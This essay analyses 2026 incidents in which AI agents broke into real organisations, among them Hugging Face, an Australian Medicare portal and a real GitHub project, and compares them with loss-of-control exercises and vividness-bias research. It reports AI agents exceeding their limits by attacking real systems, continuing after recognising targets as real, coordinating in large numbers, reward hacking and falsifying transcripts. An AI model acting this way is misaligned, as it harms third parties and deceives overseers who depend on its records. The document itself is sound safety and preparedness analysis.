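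Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructs the events from a conference talk by OpenAI. He writes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and was told they already had been. By then the attack had largely died down, partly because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs. The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine its internal response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from the company itself.

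### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had broken into three organisations. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, the test machines were connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were not. The models mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. One published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Another scanned about 9,000 targets before it got into one, then stopped when it realised the target was real. The oldest of the three models kept going after realising that its target was real.

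Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure in how its models behave, but later findings cast some doubt on that view. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. In October the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published reviews of a separate test, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model continued even when it had information that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, so telling a model the truth about its targets will not always stop it. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0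 to 13 per cent for three other models.

In the Australian incident, a single OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, on 19 June after the portal blocked its access to some information. The agent was researching public spending on medicine in what ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes as an internal test. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister as calling the impact "relatively minor".

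The slow disclosure caused more trouble than the break-in. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released on 23 November, says staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. The prime minister wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, an OpenAI executive agrees that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

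| Feature | Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three incidents | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it began | Internal cybersecurity test | Cybersecurity tests with an outside partner | Internal test of online research |
| What the agents seemed to be after | A passing score | A passing score | An answer to a research question |
| Human error | Early warnings did not reach the right people | A misunderstanding left internet access open | Fewer safeguards than public models; a slow and badly addressed warning |
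| Agents acting together | About 700 | None reported, in six runs | One agent |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, in a later search | OpenAI, in a later search |
| Time to disclosure | OpenAI named itself 10 days after the main intrusion began | Three to four months for the earliest; three days once Anthropic knew | 83 days until OpenAI told the government |
| Known harm | Stolen credentials and limited private data | Stolen credentials, several hundred database rows, malicious code on 15 systems | Non-public statistics and file names seen |

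### What people had written beforehand

Loss of control was already a familiar subject of written analysis before January 2026, when the earliest of these break-ins occurred. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) made it one of three scenarios for which the American government should prepare. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warned that governments and developers had no shared way of detecting loss of control and no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) analysed loss of control as a matter of degree.

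Two more reports appeared in May 2026, before OpenAI's incidents but after some of Anthropic's. A summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) lists 44 incidents in which models misbehaved, and says that models cheated in at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes responses for three classes of severity.

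The next table compares these reports with the published accounts of exercises covered in earlier sections, mainly RAND's Robot Insurgency, Intelligence Rising, the AI 2027 exercise and the 2024 exercises by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. "In part" means that an account described something similar but not the detail that mattered in 2026. The marks for the longer analyses are based on their main findings.

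| Feature of the incidents | Exercise reports | Earlier written analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Began in a company's own tests | No | In part: models cheated during tests |
| Agents wanted to pass a test or finish a task | No: their aims were unknown, random or invented | Yes: research on cheating for reward |
| Warnings got lost and people misunderstood each other | In part: companies neglected safety | In part: no agreed threshold for raising an alarm |
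| Many agents worked together | In part: RAND's scenario had many rogue agents | In part: models might copy themselves |
| Victims did not notice | In part: players discovered thefts late | In part: weak methods of detection |
| Companies were slow to tell victims | In part: governments relied on companies for information | In part: a call to consider mandatory reporting |
| The harm was limited | In part: CISA simulated an ordinary security incident | In part: scales of severity |

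The exercises are not ahead in any row. They come closest where many agents act together, but RAND's organisers wrote those agents into the scenario, so the players did not discover them. Neither the exercises nor the written reports described agents with separate tasks finding each other and starting to share out the work, as happened in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, called it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

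The written research improved on the exercises most in anticipating what the agents were after. OpenAI points to an experiment from about a decade ago in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same rewards instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, and METR had found much more elaborate versions by May. By contrast, Smith and colleagues report that the players in Robot Insurgency wanted a psychological analysis of what the rogue AI intended. The investigators of the July attack could read much of the agents' reasoning in over a thousand transcripts, although agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated. The invented engineer who played the bill-paying agent and split up a bill resembled the real agents more than RAND's rogue AI did.

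### The best case for the exercises

The exercises better anticipated the questions people faced after the break-ins. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted to identify the attacker quickly, and for four days after Hugging Face's disclosure even OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. But this similarity comes more from RAND's scenario, which hid the attacker's identity, than from the players.

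The players also wanted a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack, which seems to have been their own idea. The Australian government later had to consider whether an agent's unintended break-in was a crime. Somani and colleagues had already written about AI systems causing unintended harm, but the main findings of their report do not cover how a government would recognise such a case. The players' request is therefore the best candidate for a discovery that the exercise added. It is a modest discovery, because it concerns the response to a failure and an analyst listing what investigators need to know after a cyberattack might well have included it.

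A second candidate comes from RAND's European exercises, where officials wanted to agree in advance on when a problem becomes a crisis. Two months after the report on the exercises came out, Australian officials rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact, and news of it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The difficulty raised in the exercises was real, but Somani and colleagues had pointed out the missing threshold a year earlier.

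But the written baseline is not fully independent of the exercises. Gruetzemacher was one of the three facilitators of Intelligence Rising, and van Soest helped write both the 2025 RAND report and the report on the European exercises. If either of them first had an idea during a game and then put it in an analysis, the comparison would wrongly attribute the idea to written analysis. A dated record of the games might show where the idea first appeared, but few organisers keep one.

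### How far the comparison can be trusted

The seven features were chosen after the incidents, and a broader description would have made the exercises look more accurate. Robot Insurgency would match the July attack very well if the attack were described only as uncontrolled AI agents carrying out a cyberattack that nobody could trace at first. But *AI Emergency Preparedness* had described much of the same scenario at that level of detail in 2024. Narrower descriptions would have made both methods look less accurate, because nobody predicted a message board or a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

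The seven break-ins and attempts described here also amount to fewer than seven independent tests. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in evaluations built by the same partner and shared an underlying misconfiguration. OpenAI was responsible for two of the others. It has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, so the famous cases may not be typical of the rest.

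This comparison does not include private exercises. OpenAI may have rehearsed an escape from a test in one of its safety drills. If it did, either the people who needed the lesson in May did not get it or the lesson was wrong, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Organisers could also fairly object that they meant their exercises to prepare people, not to forecast events, but then they cannot count a later incident's resemblance to an exercise as evidence of foresight.

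### Staged deaths and incidents that began in tests

Many of the AI exercises involved deaths or the threat of war. None of the accounts of the 2026 incidents reports a death.

When an exercise opens with an obvious emergency, players get no practice at noticing a quiet one. The Australian government went 83 days without knowing that anything had happened. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either. Practice at responding would not have helped them until somebody told them what had happened.

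After the Medicare breach, in which a list of file names was stolen, the prime minister raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, and the government set up a taskforce and considered whether the company had broken the law. Organisers of exercises choose more dramatic openings, partly because senior people have little time and so small an incident seems unlikely to interest a cabinet. But a minor incident can take up a government's time when it is the first of its kind and the company responsible has waited months to report it.

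Most of the known AI incidents began in tests, partly because companies looked for them there. Anthropic found its cases by searching the records of tests and later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own research and training. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of evaluation and training runs, and now spends more than $500,000 a day looking for other incidents. Such searches may miss incidents that began when a customer used a model, so they do not show that AI incidents mostly begin in tests. A more substantial reason for the pattern is that companies remove safeguards during tests to see what a model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found.

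Milder incidents don't refute scenarios of worse ones. Suppose one AI break-in in 50 leads to a catastrophe, and each is independent. The chance of seven break-ins without a catastrophe would be 87 per cent (0.98⁷), so the record so far is what we would expect even if the danger were serious. A hundred break-ins without a catastrophe would be more reassuring, but at the same rate there would still be a 13 per cent chance of that happening.

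The incidents also do not confirm the worse scenarios, although OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot". The agents gained extensive control over parts of Hugging Face's systems, and the harm stayed limited largely because they were looking for information about a scoring program. Agents with the same access and a different aim could have done far more damage, but the attack provides little evidence about how likely such agents are.

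## Why imagined scenarios come to seem more likely than they are

Organisers have practical reasons for choosing scenarios more dramatic than the incidents of 2026, but psychologists have found that drama also affects which dangers people remember, which they pass on and how likely they think each one is. Vividness bias is the tendency to recall, report or believe a possibility more readily because it is concrete, dramatic or easy to picture. The evidence for it differs between these three steps.

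Suppose the bill-paying company lists 20 ways its release could fail, and 15 of them involve criminals. The team has thought too much about crime, but it may still give each crime a sensible probability of 1 per cent. Another team might write a balanced list but keep only the crimes when shortening it to one page for the directors. Or the directors might read a balanced page and still put the chance of a fraud ring at 30 per cent when it is 3 per cent. Correcting one of these mistakes would leave the other two in place.

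### Failures that come to mind first

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, show how it can fail. They gave students 60 seconds to list seven-letter words ending in "-ing", or seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every such "-ing" word also has "n" as its sixth letter, so the "n" list should have been at least as long. Students listed an average of 6.4 words for "-ing" but only 2.9 for "n". When other students estimated how many words of each kind four pages of a novel would contain, their median guesses were 13.4 for "-ing" and 4.7 for "n".

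In an exercise, asking how criminals could rob the agent may bring out more failures than asking how the agent could fail, even though every robbery is a failure. The vivid prompt helps people search one part of their memory, but they may then forget how many other failures are possible.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) measured how badly people forget possibilities they aren't shown. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. The full version of theirs, which covered the reasons a car might not start, had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition, plus one for all other problems. Some people saw a version with three of the named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw.

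People who noticed the gap should have counted the missing failures under "all other problems". The table uses the results for this experiment given in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The last column comes from the estimates of similar people who saw the full tree.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
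|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, which seems a little harsh. Mechanics who saw the full tree attributed 38 of every 100 failures to the branches missing from the shortened one. Those who saw the shortened tree moved about 16 of those 38 into "all other problems", while students moved 6 of 39. The mechanics' expertise apparently helped, but they still missed more than half of what had been removed.

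Some of the insensitivity to what the diagram left out may have been reasonable. A person could count a corroded starter cable as a battery problem, or assume that nobody would draw such a diagram without including the ignition. But players in an exercise also assume that the organisers have included everything important. If the briefing describes an AI that escapes but omits a misunderstanding with a testing partner, players will tend to think the escape is most of the problem.

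In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures of all kinds were less likely. Leaving out dull failures can therefore make people worry too little about a system as a whole, even while they worry too much about the failures they are shown.

### What gets into the report

An exercise produces more material than anyone will read, so somebody has to choose what gets read. The best evidence about how drama affects such choices comes from newspaper coverage of causes of death. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to estimate how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. Two researchers later counted articles about the same causes in two American newspapers, reading alternate months over a year. The table pairs causes that killed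 similar numbers of people.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Articles in the two newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 99 | 564 | 21 |
| Lightning | 107 | 91 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 | 528 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 2,848 | 1 |

People thought that tornadoes killed six times as many Americans as lightning, when lightning killed slightly more. Their estimate for homicide was less than a third of the true figure, although accounts of this research often say that people overestimate murder. People underestimated nearly every common cause of death and overestimated most of the rare ones, whether or not they were dramatic. They overestimated murder only relative to less dramatic causes that killed about as many people.

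After the researchers adjusted for the actual frequency of each cause of death, people's estimates correlated strongly with the number of deaths that newspapers reported (0.89 and 0.85). Editors may choose subjects that readers already worry about, so this doesn't prove that the newspapers misled anyone. Many people were also sure of their mistakes. In a follow-up, 30 per cent gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that murder was more common than suicide, when suicide was in fact more common.

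A debate about genetic engineering in the 1970s was closer to AI researchers' situation. Scientists publicly raised the remote possibility that new organisms could escape from laboratories. People first praised them for acting responsibly. Then, according to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received", until many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Tom's Hardware did something similar on a small scale when it retold the Axios article about AI companies' planning mainly as a story about a rogue AI.

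An exercise's organisers write its after-action report, and their biases may differ from those of journalists. RAND's search for recurring themes, for example, could drop a striking idea that only one player had but keep a dull request for more expertise. The newspaper study is therefore good evidence that drama affects what the public hears about an exercise, but much weaker evidence that it affects what organisers write down.

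### Imagining an outcome

Nobody can remember an AI takeover, so memory alone can't explain why one might come to seem likely. In 1982, Kahneman and Tversky proposed a second shortcut, the simulation heuristic, in which people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can construct a story that leads to it. People who spend an afternoon playing out an AI takeover come away with such a story, which may make a takeover seem more likely to them.

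Some evidence suggests that merely imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, conducted before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season match, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

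Carroll asked some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and this made no further difference. This matters for premortems because people who assume that a plan has failed may become less confident in it even if all their explanations are poor. But the football result was mixed, and some students may have taken the instruction to imagine Carter's victory as a hint that he was ahead.

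Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues (1985) told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others read about vaguer ones, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who imagined catching it thought they were more likely to get it when the symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely when the symptoms were vague.

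The researchers attributed this to the effort of imagining the disease, which students apparently took as a sign that it was improbable. Psychologists have long asked how much the feeling of ease contributes to such judgments, and Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) examined the question in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies.

If the disease result carries over, an exercise could make a scenario seem either more or less likely than it is. Robots attacking a city are easy to picture, so imagining an attack could make it seem more likely. It is much harder to imagine 1,200 agents leaving each other notes about a scoring program, or an institution slowly losing the ability to check its own software. A group that spends an hour struggling to imagine one of these failures might leave thinking it less likely than before, even though it is more realistic than a robot attack.

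### A story and its parts

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. If A and B are any two events, then

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The probability that two events, A and B, both happen can't be higher than the probability that A happens, because every situation in which both happen is also one in which A happens. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction rule. To test whether professional forecasters follow it, they asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 to estimate the probability of some events in the following year. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work.

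One group estimated the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average answers (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high guesses) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The second average was more than three times the first, even though an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension.

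The same thing happened with less political subjects. Forecasters put the probability of a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 per cent on its own and at 0.36 per cent when it came with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Students put the chance of a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2 per cent, and at 3.1 per cent when the flood followed an earthquake in California.

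Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked how likely various conclusions were. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent of students ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the conclusion added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 per cent ranked it higher. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and is not the first thing people would have thought of. Good scenario writers look for such motives. "The AI disables its off switch" sounds like a malfunction, but "the AI disables its off switch because it could not finish its task if someone turned it off" sounds like something that might happen, even though it describes fewer possible cases.

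Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about catastrophic risks from AI, uses the Polish example in *Conjunction Fallacy* to warn against futurists who add many details to their predictions. The warning also applies to detailed accounts of an AI catastrophe.

No forecaster in Istanbul answered both questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. Some who saw only the suspension may not have thought of Poland, while those who read about an invasion learned of a plausible route to a suspension. The two averages can't both be right, but the 0.14 per cent may have been too low. In that case, the scenario reminded people of a danger they had overlooked, which is what an exercise is supposed to do.

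Other tests remove this excuse by showing both statements to the same person. When 115 students were asked about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58 per cent wrongly thought it more likely that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. However, Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce errors, and they acknowledge that the results don't show how common such errors are in ordinary life.

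### Why more detail brings more belief

*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, offers a general account of these results. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone compares a hypothesis H with its alternative A, the judged probability of H is

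P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s is the support. Unpacking a description, which means naming some of the cases it covers, generally increases its support. It may remind people of cases they had forgotten, or give more weight to cases they already had in mind.

Suppose someone asks a director of the bill-paying company for the chance that the release will fail. For her, "the release fails" has a support of 2 and "the release succeeds" has a support of 8, so she answers 2/10, or 20 per cent. After a premortem, the question becomes whether the release will fail because of fraud, exhausted reviewers, a bank outage or anything else. The support for failure rises to 3 and her answer rises to 3/11, or 27 per cent, even though nothing about the agent has changed.

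If the team also spends an hour listing ways the release could go well, and the support for success rises from 8 to 12, her answer returns to 3/15, or 20 per cent. She cannot tell from the theory which answer is right. If she had forgotten about the bank, 27 per cent may be the better estimate. Most AI exercises unpack only the catastrophe, so participants hear in detail how things go wrong, while "things turn out fine" remains a single phrase.

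The theory also doesn't explain some of people's judgments. It implies that the judged chances of two exclusive possibilities, such as success and failure, should always add up to one. In experiments by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, people's answers sometimes added up to more than one and sometimes to less, so their paper, *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, extends the theory. Adding detail to a scenario usually raises its judged probability, but an organiser can't assume that it always will.

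In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied the accuracy of political experts for two decades, describes experiments in which experts worked through scenarios. The topics included the future of Canada, where the province of Quebec might have seceded. After considering scenarios that led to several outcomes, only one of which could happen, the experts gave the outcomes probabilities that added up to more than one.

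Suppose an expert gives Canada a 70 per cent chance of staying together, then gives peaceful secession 30 per cent after reading a convincing story about it, and bitter secession 25 per cent after reading another. Each estimate looks reasonable alone, but they add up to 125 per cent. Because the total can't exceed 100, Tetlock's experts must have been wrong about at least one probability, whatever happened to Canada. In Carroll's election study, nobody could tell which group of students was too confident until the votes were counted, and perhaps not even afterwards.

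Open-minded experts took each story seriously, which made them more prone to overestimating the likelihood of imagined scenarios than experts who interpreted everything through one big idea. But Tetlock had found that the open-minded experts were generally better forecasters, and a facilitator would probably want to invite people like them to an exercise.

This check works only for outcomes that exclude each other, such as "the AI keeps control", "people regain control" and "people never lose control". Few organisers could therefore repeat it on the scenarios they have already run. The probabilities of RAND's nine scenarios, for example, can't all be added together, because a pandemic and a cyberattack could both happen.

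### Five likely steps and twenty dull faults

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible, but could be very misleading when used to estimate probabilities. One reason they gave is that people judge an outcome reached by a series of likely steps to be more likely than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways.

The dramatic story has five steps. A fraud ring hides instructions in an invoice, the agent follows them, the reviewers approve the payments, the off switch fails to stop them, and the bank can't get the money back. Suppose each step has a probability of 0.7, given that the earlier ones have happened. Every step is more likely than not, so the story feels likely as it unfolds, but the probability that all five happen is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17.

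The other risks are twenty dull faults, such as an expired certificate, a supplier paid twice or an amount read in the wrong currency. Each independently has a 2 per cent chance of happening. Hardly anyone would hold a crisis exercise about a 2 per cent chance of an expired certificate. But the chance of at least one of the twenty faults is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent, nearly twice the chance of the dramatic story.

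The company should still take the fraud ring seriously. If the fraud would cost £5 million and each dull fault £20,000, the expected loss is about £850,000 from the fraud and £8,000 from all the dull faults together. The directors would then be right to worry mostly about the fraud, as long as they did not also believe it was the most likely way for the release to go wrong. The 33 per cent figure also depends on the faults being independent. If one careless engineer causes all of them, they will tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one will be lower.

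The calculation can also mislead in the opposite direction. Multiplying the five steps gives 17 per cent, which is the chance of losing the £5 million in this particular way. If there are five other independent routes to the same loss, each with a 5 per cent chance, the total rises to 36 per cent (1 − 0.83 × 0.95⁵). A sceptic who treats 17 per cent as the total chance of the loss would therefore underestimate it. People who dismiss AI catastrophe because one story about it has many steps make the same mistake. They have shown that the story is unlikely, which its author may well have conceded, but have said little about other ways a catastrophe could happen.

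### Good-story bias

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "good-story bias" in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He argued that people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films and novels, because that is where they meet most descriptions of the future. Writers choose futures that make good stories, so people should suspect that they overestimate how likely those futures are and underestimate the boring ones.

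Bostrom's example was a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and without anything taking its place. This may be more probable than a story in which heroes fight off an army of robots, but hardly anyone would pay to watch it. He advised treating dramatic possibilities as less likely and dull ones as more likely. He added that this correction might raise the estimated total risk of extinction, since some of the dull possibilities are fatal. His argument therefore doesn't justify dismissing worries about AI as science fiction.

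Bostrom argued for the bias but did not test it, and its size is unknown. Exercise designers also have a practical reason to prefer good stories, because players need something to do. A catastrophe that kills everyone almost at once would leave them too little to do, as would one that unfolds over thirty years without requiring a decision from anyone. Leaving the European Union out of The Endgame was a sensible design choice for this reason, but it had nothing to do with the EU's likely importance. Failures with a visible opponent, a deadline and a few powerful decision-makers suit a game well, so these are the ones players will have imagined by the end.

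### The case against worrying about vividness

Vividness may matter less than it seems to. In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments that compared vivid and dull versions of the same information, such as concrete and abstract wording, or a message with and without pictures. In most of them, the vivid version was no more persuasive. Case histories did tend to sway people more than statistics, but that may be because people make poor use of statistics.

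Taylor and Thompson's review is more than 40 years old, and later meta-analyses are a better source for the size of the effect. The experiments it covers give little reason to share critics' usual assumption that lurid details, such as the deaths in Los Angeles in RAND's scenario, distort players' judgment. But those experiments mostly tested the style of a message, while Carroll and Sherman asked people to do the imagining themselves. An exercise involves both, and the hours players spend imagining may change their beliefs more than the scenario's gruesome opening does.

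Taylor and Thompson also pointed out that people in a laboratory have to pay attention to whatever the experimenter gives them. Elsewhere, people choose what to read, and a vivid report may have more influence simply because it gets read. On that view, the main danger is that vividness affects which stories people notice and pass on, and their beliefs change later, after they have seen the same few stories many times.

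Another objection is that many errors in judging probability can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies instead. Collins reviews this argument, made by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had found part of this themselves. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of students wrongly gave the second group the larger share. When they asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25 per cent made this error, as did 11 per cent of students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

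Collins is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's research programme, but less so to his wish to discredit the earlier findings. Gigerenzer's objection is only partly helpful for AI. A company can ask how many of its next 100 releases will have a serious fault, but if someone is asked how many of 100 civilisations lose control of their AI systems, it is less clear what they should picture, and their answer may just restate their original hunch.

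The most serious reply is that people also make bad judgments without vivid scenarios. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, who had trouble conceiving of floods that had never occurred. They seemed to think it wasn't worth preparing for losses greater than those from the largest flood they remembered. Someone who judges AI this way will conclude that the worst possible incident is slightly worse than the attack on Hugging Face. People who rely on memory will estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented danger as close to zero, and imagining it may be the only way to raise that estimate.

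MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes 2021 research in which pairing facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of pandemic risks. The researchers could give participants real information about the risk, but someone running an exercise about losing control of AI can't.

Without such information, it is hard to know whether a change of mind has gone too far. Suppose an official thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious AI incident in her sector next year. After playing through one in an exercise, she raises her estimate to 3 per cent. If the true figure is 2 per cent, she now overestimates the danger, but her estimate is much closer to the truth than it was before.

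### What anyone has measured

Nobody appears to have measured vividness bias in an AI exercise. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that players changed their minds, but they have not published probabilities from before and after the games. The premortem experiments measured confidence in plans, mostly with no way to tell how much was justified. The claim that AI exercises can make dramatic failures seem too likely is therefore an inference from findings about elections, floods, cars and Cold War diplomacy. The inference is reasonable because the pattern appears so often, but the size of the effect among officials or engineers is unknown.

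The missing measurement would not be difficult to make. At the end of a game about rogue AI agents, an organiser could randomly split the players into two groups. One would estimate the chance that AI causes at least 1,000 deaths in the next ten years, and the other would estimate the chance that this happens by the route they had just played. If the second group gave higher answers on average, the players would be rating one route to the outcome as more likely than the outcome by any route, which is impossible. The organiser could detect this error without knowing the true risk of either. The usual explanation, that the first group had not thought of that route, would not apply because everyone had just played it.

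Testing whether reports favour dramatic findings would require the organisers' notes. Someone who had not attended could rate each remark for how dramatic and how well supported it was, without knowing which remarks had reached the final report. If dramatic remarks were included more often than equally well-supported dull ones, the report would be biased even if every sentence in it were true. RAND has notes from many of its exercises but has not published them.

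## Ways to keep the discoveries and correct for vividness

Nobody has yet measured how much a dramatic scenario distorts players' judgement, but an organiser who suspects this distortion can still change how she runs the exercise. Most of the available remedies take little effort, but the evidence for them varies a lot, and nearly all of it comes from outside AI.

### Writing before talking

Having people write alone before anyone speaks has the most experimental support. In 1958 the psychologists Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block compared groups of four who brainstormed together with sets of four people who worked alone. The people working alone produced nearly twice as many different ideas, even after repeats within each set were removed. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced much of the groups' loss to only one person being able to talk at a time. People in separate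 rooms who had to wait their turn to speak produced about as few ideas as a real group.

In a 45-minute discussion among five people, each person can talk for an average of nine minutes and spends the other 36 listening. If the first speaker describes a fraud ring, the listeners are probably thinking about fraud. Writing first lets all five people start developing their own ideas before one idea dominates the discussion.

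These experiments mostly counted ideas, so, like the 1989 experiment behind the premortem's 30 per cent claim, they don't show that the extra ideas would include more real failures. Writing alone also can't reveal a weakness that arises only when two sides respond to each other, like the waiver in the fraud game. But it takes ten minutes, and the lists also record what people expected before the exercise.

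### People who know different things

Suppose one person in 20 would notice that the bill-paying agent's off switch leaves scheduled payments in place. A team of five such people has a 23 per cent chance of including someone who notices (1 − 0.95⁵). If a banker would notice half the time, adding one banker raises that chance more than adding 13 more people like the first five. The case for recruiting people with different knowledge rests mostly on this kind of calculation, and it depends on the organiser guessing correctly which knowledge is missing.

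The banker may not speak even if she is invited. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups to choose between imaginary candidates for student body president. They gave some facts about the candidates to every member and others to only one. The groups tended to discuss the facts everyone already had, so they often missed the best candidate. A mixed team therefore needs the written lists even more than a uniform one.

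The incidents of 2026 suggest that AI exercises would benefit from including the people who maintain a test's scoring program or the network that is supposed to isolate the test. They seldom play cabinet ministers in a simulated crisis, but they may know more about how an agent would get out than the former officials who do.

### Dull failures, slow failures and false alarms

An organiser can also require some of the failures to be undramatic, for example five with no villain, five that take more than a year and five that would never make the news. The fault-tree experiments give some reason to expect this to help. So do the reviews at the Savannah River nuclear site, where staff who had guide lists, and also more information, found risks that the premortems had missed.

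Nobody appears to have tested a quota itself. People who must list five slow failures will list five even if they can't think of any good ones, so the extra entries need the same checking as the rest.

Slow failures are also hard to play, but changing the players' task could help. The facilitator could hand a team ten routine monthly reports on an AI system, two of which contain early signs of trouble, and ask which ones they would investigate. A team that investigated all ten would find both problems, so the facilitator should also count false alarms. The exercise would give officials practice at noticing quiet problems.

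### Changing the rules between runs

If players race ahead in every run of a game, the organiser needs to know whether they would still do so under other rules. The earlier experiments with language models showed how much one line about a side's objective might matter. The war gamers who ran the border-crisis trial say in War on the Rocks that most of the self-described analytic games they have reviewed had too few control runs and did not adequately estimate how likely their results were to be due to chance. They also think that games push people strongly to act, which real crises often don't. A version in which doing nothing is the best move would test whether players act anyway.

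Seven rules that can each take two forms give 128 combinations, too many to test in practice. Statistical designs can cover all seven rules in eight runs, with each form of each rule appearing in four of them. But these designs work only if the rules don't affect each other, and in Payne's nuclear games a deadline may have mattered mainly because of the story that came with it. With only eight runs, chance could also heavily influence the results. An organiser with eight sessions would probably learn more by choosing the one rule she most suspects and running four sessions with each form of it, as a rough check.

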